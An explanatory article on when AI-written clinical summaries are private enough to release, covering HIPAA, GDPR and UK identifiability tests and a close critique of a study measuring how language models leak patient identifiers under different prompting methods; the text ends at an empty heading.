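# Privacy and usefulness in AI-written clinical summaries: when a summary is safe to release

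## What a clinical summary contains and what releasing it requires

A clinical summary is a short account of a patient's illness and treatment, drawn from a longer medical record. The most familiar kind is the discharge summary, which a hospital doctor writes when a patient goes home or moves to another institution. Its main reader is whoever looks after the patient next, usually a family doctor or a specialist clinic. That reader may have only a few minutes to learn why the patient came in, what the staff found and did, which medicines have changed, and what still needs checking.

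Language models can now write these summaries by abstractive summarization, which restates the main content of the source document (the full record or note) in new words. Extractive summarization instead copies whole sentences. *How Private are Language Models in Abstractive Summarization?* (Hughes, Aletras and Ma, 2025) cites earlier research in which adapted models did better than medical experts at summarizing clinical text. The paper's own medical data come from *Discharge Me!*, a collection of hospital records in which source documents average 1,778 words and summaries 375. Presidio, a software tool that searches text for personal details, found an average of 61 in each source document and 8 in each summary. Condensing a record to about a fifth of its length therefore removes most of the personal details even when no one is trying to remove them, but some remain.

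Rephrasing also makes identifying details left in a summary harder to find. If a summarizer copies sentences from the record, someone can search the summary for the patient's birth date and delete it. A model that rewrites can turn the birth date into "in her early sixties", which still reveals her approximate age but won't turn up in a search for the record's wording.

None of this matters much while the summary stays with the people treating the patient, because they already know who she is. It matters when the summary is released, meaning passed to anyone outside the patient's care, from approved researchers to the public. Hughes and colleagues mention good reasons for release, which are matching patients to clinical trials, looking for patterns in treatment outcomes, and compiling databases for the study of chronic disease. A private summary, one that does not reveal who the patient is,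 would serve all of these purposes if it kept enough medical information.

### One patient, two summaries

Ruth Calloway is an invented patient. She is 61, Black, and keeps bees for a living in Ashby Falls, an equally invented small town in northeastern Vermont. In July 2026 a single bee sting nearly killed her. The hospital found that she has systemic mastocytosis, a rare disease in which mast cells, the immune cells that set off allergic reactions, build up in the body. Her hospital doctor might write this for the doctor who sees her next:

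> Ruth Calloway, 61, is a commercial beekeeper from Ashby Falls, Vermont. She collapsed after one bee sting on July 9, 2026, and needed two doses of epinephrine. Her tryptase was still 38 ng/mL two days after she recovered, and a bone marrow biopsy confirmed systemic mastocytosis. Her brother died after a wasp sting in 2019. She went home on July 16 with two epinephrine auto-injectors and a daily antihistamine. She must stay away from the hives until the allergy clinic sees her on July 30. Please test her for hereditary alpha-tryptasemia.

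Tryptase is an enzyme that mast cells give off, and hereditary alpha-tryptasemia is an inherited trait that raises it and can make allergic reactions worse. A version for release might run:

> An adult in late middle age had a life-threatening reaction to a single insect sting and needed two doses of epinephrine. Tryptase remained high after recovery, and a bone marrow biopsy confirmed systemic mastocytosis. A close relative has also had a severe sting reaction. The patient went home after a week with two epinephrine auto-injectors and a daily antihistamine. The patient's outdoor work carries a continuing risk of stings, and an allergy clinic will advise on that risk before the patient returns to work.

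The name is the easy case, because only the next doctor needs it, to match the summary to the right patient. The doctor also uses the exact admission date to time a repeat blood test and notice if the clinic appointment is overdue. But that date could identify the patient to anyone in Ashby Falls who remembers the day the ambulance came. A researcher can usually manage with the length of the stay, so the released version keeps "after a week" and leaves out the date.

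The patient's town matters clinically because an ambulance may take a long time to get there, which is one reason to send her home with two injectors. It also makes her easier to identify, since it narrows the search from a country to a few thousand people. Her age helps a doctor judge her other risks and choose drugs, and giving it as "late middle age" keeps much of that usefulness for research.

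The occupation is harder to handle. It may be the most important line for the allergy clinic, since this patient works every day among the insects that could kill her, but it is also the first thing her neighbors would mention about her. "Outdoor work" widens the group to farmers, gardeners and foresters and keeps the reason for the clinic visit, but those two words alone would leave the clinic badly informed.

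The diagnosis has to stay because a summary without it is useless to anyone studying the disease. The brother's death suggests an inherited trait that the next doctor may want to test for, but it is also the sort of death that local newspapers report with names. The released version mentions only a severe reaction in a close relative, which still suggests inheritance without revealing that the relative died.

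Her race is not relevant to the care of this condition, and both summaries leave it out. The doctor's version indicates her sex only through pronouns. Removing it from the released version also makes that version less useful, because researchers comparing the disease in men and women can no longer use the case.

### Identifiers, and what removing them achieves

A direct identifier, such as Ruth's name or medical record number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier does so only in combination with others. Ruth's age, state, occupation and diagnosis each fit other people, but together they can identify her. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents. If the date of birth is reduced to the year and the ZIP code to its first three digits, the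 share falls to about 0.04 percent.

A rare disease makes a patient easier to identify. Suppose one person in 10,000 has systemic mastocytosis. Vermont has roughly 650,000 residents, so about 65 of them would have it. Knowing the patient is a woman halves the group, and knowing she is 61 probably cuts it to one or two people, even without any other details from the summary.

De-identification means removing or replacing listed identifiers in a text. It does not guarantee that nobody can recognize the patient. Pseudonymization is a form of de-identification that replaces real identifiers with invented ones or with codes, so that Ruth Calloway becomes Anna Lind or Patient 4471. If the hospital keeps a key that links the code to the name, it can reverse the replacement. Researchers also use invented identifiers for testing. Hughes and colleagues started with hospital notes that had blanks in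 place of names and dates, and had GPT-4o fill them from made-up profiles so that they could test whether other models revealed the identifiers.

Anonymization is a stronger term than de-identification, and in European law it means the person is no longer identifiable. Research papers often use "anonymized" for text with the names blanked out, which is only de-identification, so readers have to check which meaning each paper intends. Re-identification is working out which person a de-identified text describes. A leak is an identifying detail from the source document that appears in the summary, whether or not anyone uses it.

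HHS sets out three conditions for re-identification by linkage, which means matching a text against another source. The record must be distinctive, another source must contain the same features together with a name, and there must be a way to connect the two. Ruth's tryptase level of 38 is distinctive enough, but hardly anyone outside the hospital has a list of names and tryptase levels, and the figure will be different at the next test. Her brother's obituary, however, is public, does not change, and probably names his surviving sister. The price of a source also affects the risk. HHS notes that the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could carry more risk in North Carolina.

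### The American list: Safe Harbor

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs identifiable health information held by health care providers, health plans, billing clearinghouses and the firms that work for them. Once one of these organizations de-identifies the information by either of two approved methods, the rule no longer restricts what the organization does with it.

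The simpler method is Safe Harbor. Its wording, in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online edition of the regulation, was current to July 16, 2026, and HHS last amended that part of the rule in 2013. The hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, and must do so for the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as for the patient:

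- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people share them
- all parts of dates except the year, and all ages over 89, which the hospital may merge into "90 or older"
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- Social Security, medical record, health plan and account numbers
- certificate or license numbers, vehicle identifiers and device identifiers
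- web addresses and internet protocol addresses
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify the patient.

Sex and race are not on the list of items to remove. The state may stay, as may the year of any event and any age up to 89. If a hospital removed only the specifically listed items from Ruth's record, it could still say that a 61-year-old Black woman, a commercial beekeeper in Vermont, collapsed after a bee sting in 2026, that her doctors diagnosed systemic mastocytosis, and that her brother died after a wasp sting in 2019. Her name, town, and ZIP code would be gone, along with the day and month. If her ZIP code began with 059, even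 those three digits would have to become 000, because 059 is among the 17 prefixes that HHS lists as having too few residents. But removing the ZIP code does little to protect her identity if the summary still describes her as a commercial beekeeper in Vermont.

Whether that text meets Safe Harbor depends on the last item in the list and on the actual-knowledge condition. HHS gives examples of both. A hospital must remove "former president of the State University" because, combined with almost any other fact, it identifies the patient. It must also remove a birth of unusually many children at once if it knows that the press covered it. A hospital also fails the test if it knows that the researcher receiving the data has a relative in them and could recognize that relative from the sequence of operations. Ruth's details are less identifying than the university president's, since many people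 keep bees, though few of them have her disease. If the hospital knows that newspapers reported her brother's death and named his family, her case comes close to the publicized birth. If nobody at the hospital knows this, the text may well pass.

The actual-knowledge condition is a weak point in Safe Harbor, at least for narrative text, because it depends on what the hospital knows, and a stranger with a search engine may know more. HHS says that a hospital does not acquire actual knowledge merely by reading studies about re-identification, because Safe Harbor was meant to be simple. Researchers have nonetheless shown that text de-identified this way can be traced back to patients.

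In free text, it can be hard to tell whether something is a listed identifier. HHS requires listed identifiers to be removed from a doctor's narrative, just as from a database field, wherever they are recognizable. But a note reading "Newark, NJ" may remain if nobody can tell whether it refers to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. Doctors' names may also remain, though in a small hospital a doctor's name indicates roughly where the patient lives. HHS warns that details of a patient's history and way of life, which make up much of a good clinical summary, may give enough context to identify her.

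### A researcher's list is a different list

Studies of privacy in language models usually count leaks using their own lists of what must be hidden. Hughes and colleagues told their models to hide all ages, including those of family members; all calendar dates, including years, seasons and holidays; cities and states; names; and any sign of gender, including "he" and "she". They also analyzed race as a category, although the instruction they printed does not mention it. The two lists quickly give different results when applied to Ruth.

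| Detail in Ruth's record | Safe Harbor's specific items | Hughes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Remove | Private |
| Ashby Falls | Remove | Private |
| Vermont | May stay | Private |
| July 9 | Remove | Private |
| 2026 | May stay | Private |
| Age 61 | May stay | Private |
| Sex, including pronouns | May stay | Private |
| Race | May stay | Private |
| Beekeeper | Not listed | Not listed |
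| Systemic mastocytosis | Not listed | Not listed |
| Brother's fatal sting | Not listed | Not listed |

The middle rows affect how to interpret any leak count. A summary that reads "she is 61" contains two leaks by the researchers' standard but none by Safe Harbor's, so a high rate of leaking summaries does not imply a high rate of unlawful ones. The researchers' stricter list is still defensible, because age and sex accounted for much of the narrowing in the Vermont calculation.

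The bottom rows are more worrying because the three details most likely to identify Ruth are on neither list. Safe Harbor at least has a catch-all item, but in the study by Hughes and colleagues, the people checking summaries disagreed over whether a parent's illnesses counted as private at all. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) addresses "contextual leakage", in which a combination of medical details identifies a patient even after every explicit identifier has been removed. Its categories are stigmatized behavior; mental health and cognitive status; social and economic circumstances; and indirect identifiers and signs of prominence. A checker using that list would at least notice the word "beekeeper" but might not report a birth date, so neither kind of list can replace the other.

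### Expert Determination

Under the other HIPAA method, a person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge must determine that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient from the text, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, is "very small", and must document the analysis. HHS requires no particular degree or certificate, though it may examine the expert's training and experience. It sets no number for "very small".

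The phrase "anticipated recipient" makes the expert's decision depend on who will get the text. An expert might approve the beekeeper version of Ruth's summary for a research team in another state that has signed an agreement not to look for patients, but reject it for a public website. Safe Harbor's list of items is the same in either case.

An expert could also begin with Ruth's occupation, since the analysis isn't limited to 18 categories. HHS suggests asking how stable a feature is, who has access to sources that link it to a name, and how far it distinguishes the patient. "Beekeeper" rates high on all three. The expert could then remove the detail, make it vaguer or alter it, and test again. HHS says a hospital may choose among methods by how useful the resulting text is, but usefulness doesn't affect whether the text meets the standard.

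Two more cautions in the HHS guidance apply to summaries. First, an expert may approve one version of the data with precise locations and approximate ages, and another with the reverse, but only after establishing that nobody could combine them. A hospital faces the same problem when it has a model write several summaries of the same patient for different recipients. Second, some experts put an end date on their approval because technology and the available public information change. An approval that assumed an outsider would need days of searching looks less secure now that a language model can do much of the searching.

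### "Minimum necessary", and why it does not apply to the next doctor

HIPAA has a separate rule for information that remains identifiable. HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that an organization must take reasonable steps to limit what it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum needed for the purpose. The organization may follow a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but it must judge each unusual request against set criteria. It needs a specific justification to hand over an entire medical record.

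The rule has six exceptions. The first is for treatment, so the limit does not apply when one health care provider discloses information to another, or requests it, for that purpose. HHS's *FAQ 208* cites this exception in response to concerns that the rule would hinder care. Ruth's doctor may therefore give the allergy clinic her name, town and occupation, and mention her brother's death, without first asking whether each detail is strictly necessary. The other exceptions cover disclosures to the patient, disclosures the patient has authorized, disclosures that other laws require, and two kinds connected with enforcing and administering HIPAA.

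Writers on AI and privacy sometimes overlook these exceptions. Guan and colleagues go too far in stating that contextual leakage "specifically breaches" the minimum necessary standard. Their own example is a response to a patient about her depression and her living in a car, and disclosures to the patient are exempt. They argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that the same clinical fact can be proper to share with a treating physician and improper to share with an unrelated party. A model that hides Ruth's occupation from her allergy clinic has failed at its task, since no rule requires it to withhold that information.

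HIPAA has a category between full disclosure for care and free release after de-identification, called the limited data set. The hospital removes 16 direct identifiers but may keep the town, the ZIP code and complete dates. It may share the result only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. As a limited data set, Ruth's summary could include Ashby Falls and July 9.

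### Europe: means reasonably likely to be used

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no equivalent of the list of 18. It applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means that the organization holding the data, or someone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them directly or indirectly, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR mentions singling out as one of these means, and a person can be singled out without anyone knowing their name.

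It was long unclear whose means of identifying people determine whether pseudonymized data is personal data. If a hospital keeps the key and sends a researcher only coded text, is the text personal data for the researcher too? The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, addressed this in September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank. It gave each comment a random code, kept the identities in a separate database, and passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the Board could connect a code with a person. Some of the people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, found the Board at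 fault.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025) summarizes the judgment as holding that pseudonymized data need not be personal data in every case or for every person. If pseudonymization effectively prevents a recipient from identifying the people in the data, they may not be identifiable for that recipient. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) quotes the reasoning that the test of reasonably likely means would have no practical effect if such data counted as personal for everybody. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the point of view of the organization that collected the data, at the time of collection. The Board should therefore have told the shareholders about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, whose provisions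 the Court interprets in line with the GDPR where the two follow the same principles.

If Ruth had been a patient in Lyon, her hospital would still hold her record, so the coded summary would remain personal data for the hospital, which would have to tell her who might receive it. Whether it was personal data for an outside researcher would depend on what the researcher could reasonably do to identify her. The analogy with Deloitte is imperfect here. Deloitte received filtered and grouped comments about a bank valuation, and the obvious way to identify the commenters was through the Board's database. A clinical summary can itself contain identifying details. Anyone who reads about a beekeeper with mastocytosis whose brother died of a sting can start searching for the patient without a key.

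After the judgment, in November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have added a paragraph to the GDPR's definition of personal data. By February 2026, a draft from the Council, where the member states' governments sit, had removed this paragraph, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on October 21, 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on standards for pseudonymization. It is not yet law because the Council must still agree on the text with the European Parliament.

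The European Data Protection Board released a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for public comment, with a deadline of October 30. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) describes the draft's approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. The paper is about genomic data, where a relative's genes can help identify a person even if no relative ever receives the dataset. Ruth's family history raises a milder form of this problem, because a sentence about her brother can also help identify her. Under the draft's approach, a hospital would need to know who will receive a summary before it could decide whether the summary is anonymous.

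### The United Kingdom: the motivated intruder

The UK kept the GDPR's test of identifiability when it left the EU. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, offers the motivated intruder test as a practical way to apply it, and retained this approach in its March 2025 anonymization guidance. An organization applying the test imagines a person who has no prior knowledge but wants to identify someone in the data. This intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and is willing to ask around, but has no specialist hacking skills and does not commit burglary. If such a person would probably succeed, the data are not anonymous.

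The test suits narrative text because it is about what a reader could do with the words, regardless of their category. An organization can try it by giving a colleague the summary and an afternoon to identify the patient with a search engine. With the beekeeper version of Ruth's summary, the colleague would search for a fatal wasp sting in Vermont in 2019, find the brother's obituary, and see that it mentions a sister who runs a honey business. The version written for release omits the state, the year, the bees and the death, so the colleague could not run the same search.

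Assuming that a reader has no prior knowledge of the patient can understate the risk of identification in a small town. The regulator also expects organizations to consider people who already know something about the patient. A neighbor in Ashby Falls who saw the ambulance arrive and had been to the brother's funeral might recognize Ruth even in the released version.

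## Instructing a model to leave out identifying details, and counting what leaks

The simplest way for a hospital to get a private summary is to give a language model the patient's record and a short list of what the summary must not reveal. In a 2025 study, Hughes and colleagues tested six ways of asking for such a summary on six models. In the best case, a single instruction removed about 86 percent of the identifying words that the same model would otherwise have repeated. Even then, nearly half of the summaries contained at least one identifying word.

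### Real records, invented patients

Hospitals can't freely share records with names in them, so Hughes and colleagues tested the models on records in which they had put invented identities in the blanks left where identifying details had been removed. The medical records came from *Discharge Me!*. For comparison, they used AsyLex, a collection of Canadian refugee cases with summaries of the judgments that average only 20 words. The refugee cases are longer than the hospital records, averaging 2,372 words against 1,778, but contain far fewer personal details, about 13 each against 61.

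For each document, a program called Faker made up a profile with a full name, age, gender, race, date and place of birth, and current address, including ZIP code and map coordinates. The profiles for hospital records were American, while those for refugee cases reflected the main countries that asylum seekers come from. GPT-4o then wrote the profile details into the text. For example, a line with blanks for a man's name and age became one about a 50-year-old Mr. Sanchez with a bowel obstruction and an admission date in September 2023.

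Because GPT-4o could have damaged the records while rewriting them, the researchers checked 200 by hand and then set a minimum BLEU score of 20 percent. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, and this minimum is lenient, since a record could lose or gain a good deal of wording and still pass. They also excluded documents without any personal details and types of detail that appeared fewer than 20 times, which left names, gender, race, dates and places. They sampled about one document in twenty from each collection, keeping the original mix of long and short texts, and set aside 743 hospital records and 303 refugee cases for testing.

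Two of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were frontier models at the time. The other four were smaller open-weight models: Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.3 70B from Meta, and Qwen-2.5 7B and 14B from Alibaba. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

### How the study counts leaks

The researchers also used GPT-4o to detect leaks. They gave it each summary and told it to extract every personal detail and label it as an age, date, location, person or gender. They then calculated three measures.

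The leaked-documents ratio is the number of summaries with at least one leak, divided by the number of source documents in the test. The private-token ratio is the number of identifying tokens (words or pieces of words) in a summary divided by the number in its source document, averaged over the test.

The true positive rate covers only details that appear in both the source document and the summary, because models sometimes invent identifiers. In the first version of the study, which Hughes and colleagues posted in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet addressed a patient as "Jane Doe", a name that was not in the record. An invented name reveals nothing about the patient, but a detector that checks only the summary can't distinguish it from a real one. The paper defines this rate in words but gives no formula, and its full results by prompting method cover only the two ratios.

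A model can be safer than another by one of the two ratios and less safe by the other. Suppose four patients have records with 50 identifying words each. Model A writes "he" or "she" once in every summary and reveals nothing else. Model B writes three summaries with no identifying words and a fourth that repeats the patient's name, address, birth date and admission dates, 20 identifying words in all.

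| | Summaries with a leak | Leaked-documents ratio | Identifying words repeated | Private-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Model B | 1 of 4 | 25% | 20 of 200 | 10% |

Model B looks four times better by the leaked-documents ratio and five times worse by the private-token ratio. Most patients would probably prefer Model A, because it names nobody. But neither ratio directly measures whether a model reveals names, since both count "she" and "Calloway" as one leaked word each. A hospital comparing models by these ratios would still have to check which words leaked.

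### Six ways of asking

The table gives the results for the two frontier models. Each cell shows the leaked-documents ratio, followed by the private-token ratio in parentheses, both in percent.

| Method | GPT-4o, hospital records | DeepSeek-Chat, hospital records | GPT-4o, refugee cases | DeepSeek-Chat, refugee cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 99.86 (19.86) | 99.58 (13.43) | 88.81 (15.72) | 86.00 (18.67) |
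| Private instruction | 71.48 (3.02) | 47.43 (1.85) | 86.18 (7.84) | 65.99 (1.79) |
| Private instruction with examples | 73.55 (3.79) | 61.99 (1.89) | 81.57 (6.13) | 45.57 (1.91) |
| Anonymize, then summarize | 84.15 (4.11) | 88.07 (3.54) | 70.39 (4.04) | 42.85 (3.06) |
| Summarize, then anonymize | 74.93 (3.71) | 71.56 (2.34) | 67.10 (3.11) | 21.09 (1.95) |
| Step-by-step questions | 83.47 (5.58) | 83.77 (3.16) | 84.21 (7.02) | 66.67 (3.56) |

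In the plain request, the researchers told the model to summarize the document and did not mention privacy. Almost every resulting summary of a hospital record contained a leak. The summaries that came with the hospital records kept about 13 percent of the personal details by Presidio's count, close to DeepSeek-Chat's private-token ratio.

The **private instruction** added a list of details to hide: ages, dates, locations, names and any sign of gender. For hospital records, this cut the private-token ratio from 19.86 to 3.02 percent for GPT-4o and from 13.43 to 1.85 percent for DeepSeek-Chat. The share of summaries with a leak fell much less, to 71.48 percent for GPT-4o and 47.43 percent for DeepSeek-Chat. A typical summary therefore still contained one or two of these details.

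The instruction had little effect on the smaller models. Llama-3.1 8B leaked in 89.25 percent of hospital summaries without it and 89.26 percent with it, and its private-token ratio fell only from 17.70 to 17.60 percent. With the instruction, Qwen-2.5 14B's private-token ratio fell by more than half, but 93.53 percent of its summaries still contained a leak. This is a problem for hospitals that want to run a small model on their own computers so that records never leave the building. Hughes and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the open-weight models.

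The wording of the instruction may also affect how much leaks, but the evidence is weak. In the 2024 version, Hughes and colleagues compared an instruction that prohibited personally identifying information in general, one that listed the types to hide, and one that told the model to pseudonymize. The general prohibition led to the least leakage, although earlier research had found that listing the types helps. But the three average private-token ratios ranged only from 12 to 17 percent, and the results behind each average varied by almost as much as the average itself.

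**Private instruction with examples** also gives the model sample summaries that contain no identifiers. On hospital records, adding the examples raised the share of DeepSeek-Chat's summaries that leaked from 47.43 to 61.99 percent, but its private-token ratio barely changed, so about as many leaks were spread over more patients. Hughes and colleagues' own figures for refugee cases don't support their conclusion that examples increase leakage in the frontier models for both kinds of document. In those cases, GPT-4o leaked less with examples by both measures, and DeepSeek-Chat's leaked-documents ratio fell by 20 percentage points while its private-token ratio rose slightly.

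**Anonymize, then summarize.** The model first rewrites the whole record without the listed details, then summarizes the rewritten record in response to a request that doesn't mention privacy. On hospital records, this method did worse than the single instruction for both frontier models. This may be because nothing in the second step stops the model from repeating a detail the first step missed. The model may also put back details the first step removed. For example, if the record mentions a hysterectomy, the model may well call the patient "she".

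In the **summarize-then-anonymize** method, the model first writes an ordinary summary and then removes the listed details from it. When removing details, the model has to check only a few hundred words instead of the whole record, but the first draft includes many details that a model told to leave out identifying information would have omitted.

In **chain-of-thought prompting**, the model first answers five questions about the record: whether it mentions the person's race, dates, names, places or gender. It then receives its own answers, the record and the private instruction, and writes the summary. The aim is for the model to notice private details and then leave them out. On hospital records, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat both leaked more with this method than with the instruction alone, perhaps because the answers bring up the private details just before the model starts writing. When the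 researchers asked the questions about these records without the private instruction, Qwen-2.5 7B's private-token ratio rose from 25.89 to 39.87 percent. On refugee cases, GPT-4o leaked slightly less with the questions than with the instruction alone, while DeepSeek-Chat's private-token ratio roughly doubled.

Llama-3.3 70B got its best results on hospital records with the questions, although Hughes and colleagues describe them as consistently worse than adding examples or anonymizing in a separate step. With the questions, 57.10 percent of its summaries contained a leak and its private-token ratio was 2.73 percent, compared with 89.69 and 14.21 percent with the private instruction alone. DeepSeek-Chat also did slightly better with the questions than when it anonymized first. A hospital would do well to test several methods on its own model, since a method that hurts one model can help another.

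A model can also leave a detail out of the summary and then disclose it in a note about its work. DeepSeek-Chat ended one refugee summary with a list of the information it had removed, which included the age 94 and the first name Annette. A hospital can largely prevent this by telling the model to return only the summary and having software delete anything after it.

### Is it better to anonymize before or after summarizing?

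Hughes and colleagues advise anonymizing after summarizing, citing DeepSeek-Chat's private-token ratio of about 2 percent for both kinds of document. But its ratio was lower with the single private instruction, at 1.85 percent for hospital records and 1.79 percent for refugee cases.

On hospital records, the leaked-documents ratio was also lower with the single instruction for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-2.5 14B, while the two Llama models did better when they anonymized afterwards. GPT-4o leaked in 71.48 percent of summaries with the instruction and 74.93 percent when it anonymized afterwards, a difference of about 26 records out of 743, which is small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-Chat's difference, 47.43 percent against 71.56 percent, is far too large to be chance.

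The figures for Qwen-2.5 7B are unreliable. Three of its leaked-documents ratios, including those for anonymizing before and after summarizing, are the same to two decimal places in the medical and legal tables. One of them is 73.03 percent, which no whole number of the 743 hospital records gives, so someone probably copied the legal figures into the medical table.

The advice fits the refugee cases much better. All six models leaked in fewer summaries when they anonymized afterwards than with the single instruction. The share of summaries with a leak fell from 65.99 to 21.09 percent for DeepSeek-Chat and from 70.97 to 24.80 percent for Llama-3.3 70B. The results may differ because the refugee cases contain fewer personal details, so an ordinary summary leaves less for the second step to catch. Another possible reason is that a refugee decision is largely about where a person comes from and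 when they fled, so it may be hard for a model to explain the decision while hiding places and dates.

Anonymizing after summarizing has more support when the alternative is anonymizing first. On hospital records, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama-3.1 8B leaked identifying details in fewer summaries when they anonymized last, while Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen-2.5 14B leaked them in more. On refugee cases, anonymizing last was better or about equal for every model.

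The 2024 version of the study found the reverse for hospital records. Hughes and colleagues then had the models write two kinds of summary, an account of the hospital stay and a set of instructions for the patient to follow at home. These are the leaked-documents ratios, in percent:

| Method | GPT-4o, hospital stay | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hospital stay | GPT-4o, home instructions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, home instructions |
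|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private instruction | 55 | 61 | 62 | 93 |
| Private instruction with one example | 34 | 46 | 48 | 70 |
| Summarize, then anonymize | 33 | 23 | 38 | 11 |
| Anonymize, then summarize | 26 | 14 | 32 | 9 |

In the 2024 version, anonymizing first leaked in the fewest summaries in every column, and adding an example helped instead of hurting. Both versions tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. The counting method also changed. The 2024 version used spaCy and FLAIR, two programs that label names and similar items in text, and its leak table covered only names, dates and locations. The 2025 detector also looked for ages and signs of gender. If anonymizing first removes names and dates well but lets ages and pronouns back in, it would look good by the 2024 count and poor by the 2025 one. Neither version reports the breakdown needed to confirm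 this.

The studies do not settle which order is better for hospital records. A hospital concerned mainly with names, dates and places has some reason to anonymize first, while one that uses the longer list has more reason to start with a single instruction. Both versions also leave out a combination in which the model writes the summary under a private instruction and then checks it in a separate step. Hughes and colleagues tried having Presidio remove identifiers before the model summarized. They report that this performed worse, but give only quality scores for it and no leak rates.

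### What the detector misses

All of the 2025 leak rates depend on GPT-4o recognizing leaks. The researchers explicitly told it to mark pronouns as signs of gender, but it missed "She" in a hospital summary beginning "She presented with sudden-onset severe headache", and "he" and "his" in a refugee case. Presidio missed these pronouns too, but human annotators caught them.

The true leaked-documents ratios are therefore probably higher than the published ones, at least by the study's own definition of a leak. Hughes and colleagues report no error rate for the detector, so we don't know how much higher. The difference could be large, because a single pronoun makes a whole summary count as leaking, and it is hard to write 300 words about a patient without one. The error matters less for a hospital following Safe Harbor, which allows pronouns.

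The detector's instructions also omit race, one of the study's five categories, from the labels GPT-4o was supposed to use. GPT-4o might still have reported race under the general request for anything identifying.

The study also used GPT-4o to write the invented identities into the records, produce some of the summaries and search all the summaries for leaks. If GPT-4o tends to overlook a certain kind of detail, it may leave that detail in its own summaries and then fail to report it, which would make its summaries look more private than those of competing models. A detector from another company would have been a useful check.

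Detectors have particular trouble with details that identify a patient only by description. In the 2024 version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described a patient as a middle-aged man with a scar on both sides of his face, and the researchers' software did not flag it. Someone who had met the man could recognize him from the scar, but scars are not among the names, dates and places that such a program looks for.

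Detectors also produce false positives. In 2024 the researchers found that their software marked words in the summaries that did not correspond to anything private in the source document. People can also disagree about what counts as a leak. The 2025 paper lists "an elderly patient" as an example of a leak but also praises the phrase for hiding the patient's exact age while keeping the summary useful, so either flagging or ignoring it could be consistent with the paper. The study's human raters, who compared summaries from two of the systems, found far fewer leaks than the automatic counts suggest.

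Researchers usually measure a detector's errors against a gold standard, a set of documents in which people have marked the identifiers. This measurement is unreliable if those people missed some. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions tailored to one institution found identifiers that both the de-identification software and the gold standard had missed. An ordinary evaluation would have counted these correct finds as errors.

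Planting known details in the text avoids some of these problems. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests summaries of groups of chatbot conversations by inserting secret strings, called canaries, into 60 percent of 3,000 artificial conversations and then searching the published summaries for exact copies. Every match is a leak, and counting matches doesn't require a model's judgment. In this test, leakage fell to zero when the summaries covered only groups of at least 25 conversations and software deleted text that fit certain patterns.

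An exact search can't find reworded details, though, so summaries that score zero copied no planted string but may still have leaked much else. An exact search and a language model would work well together on the Hughes data. The researchers already had every patient's invented name, birth date and address, so the search would give a reliable minimum count of leaks, and the model could then look for reworded details.

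### Did the models see the whole record?

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues say they set the "max sequence length" to 1,024 tokens for all models. They do not say whether this limited the models' input or output, and the answer affects what the results mean.

If the limit applied to the input, the models probably read less than half of a typical record. An average hospital record has 1,778 words, so 1,024 tokens would cover 58 percent of it if every word were a single token. Clinical text takes more than one token per word, because models split drug names and laboratory values into pieces. The private-token ratios would then be too low, since they divide by all the identifying words in a record, including those the model never read. The leaked-documents ratios might change less, because a hospital record usually begins with the patient's name, sex and dates.

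If the 1,024-token limit applied to the output, it would not have affected most of the methods, because a summary of a few hundred words fits within it. But anonymizing first requires the model to write out the entire record again. The limit would have stopped the model about halfway through an average record, and the second step would have summarized only the part already written.

An output limit seems more likely for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat, since commercial services usually accept much longer inputs and let customers cap the length of an answer. For the open-weight models, either reading is plausible. In both cases the results for anonymizing first are doubtful, which is another reason to treat the comparison between the two orders as unsettled. The 2024 version had the same ambiguity, with a limit of 2,048 tokens and records of about the same length.

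### Tests since 2025

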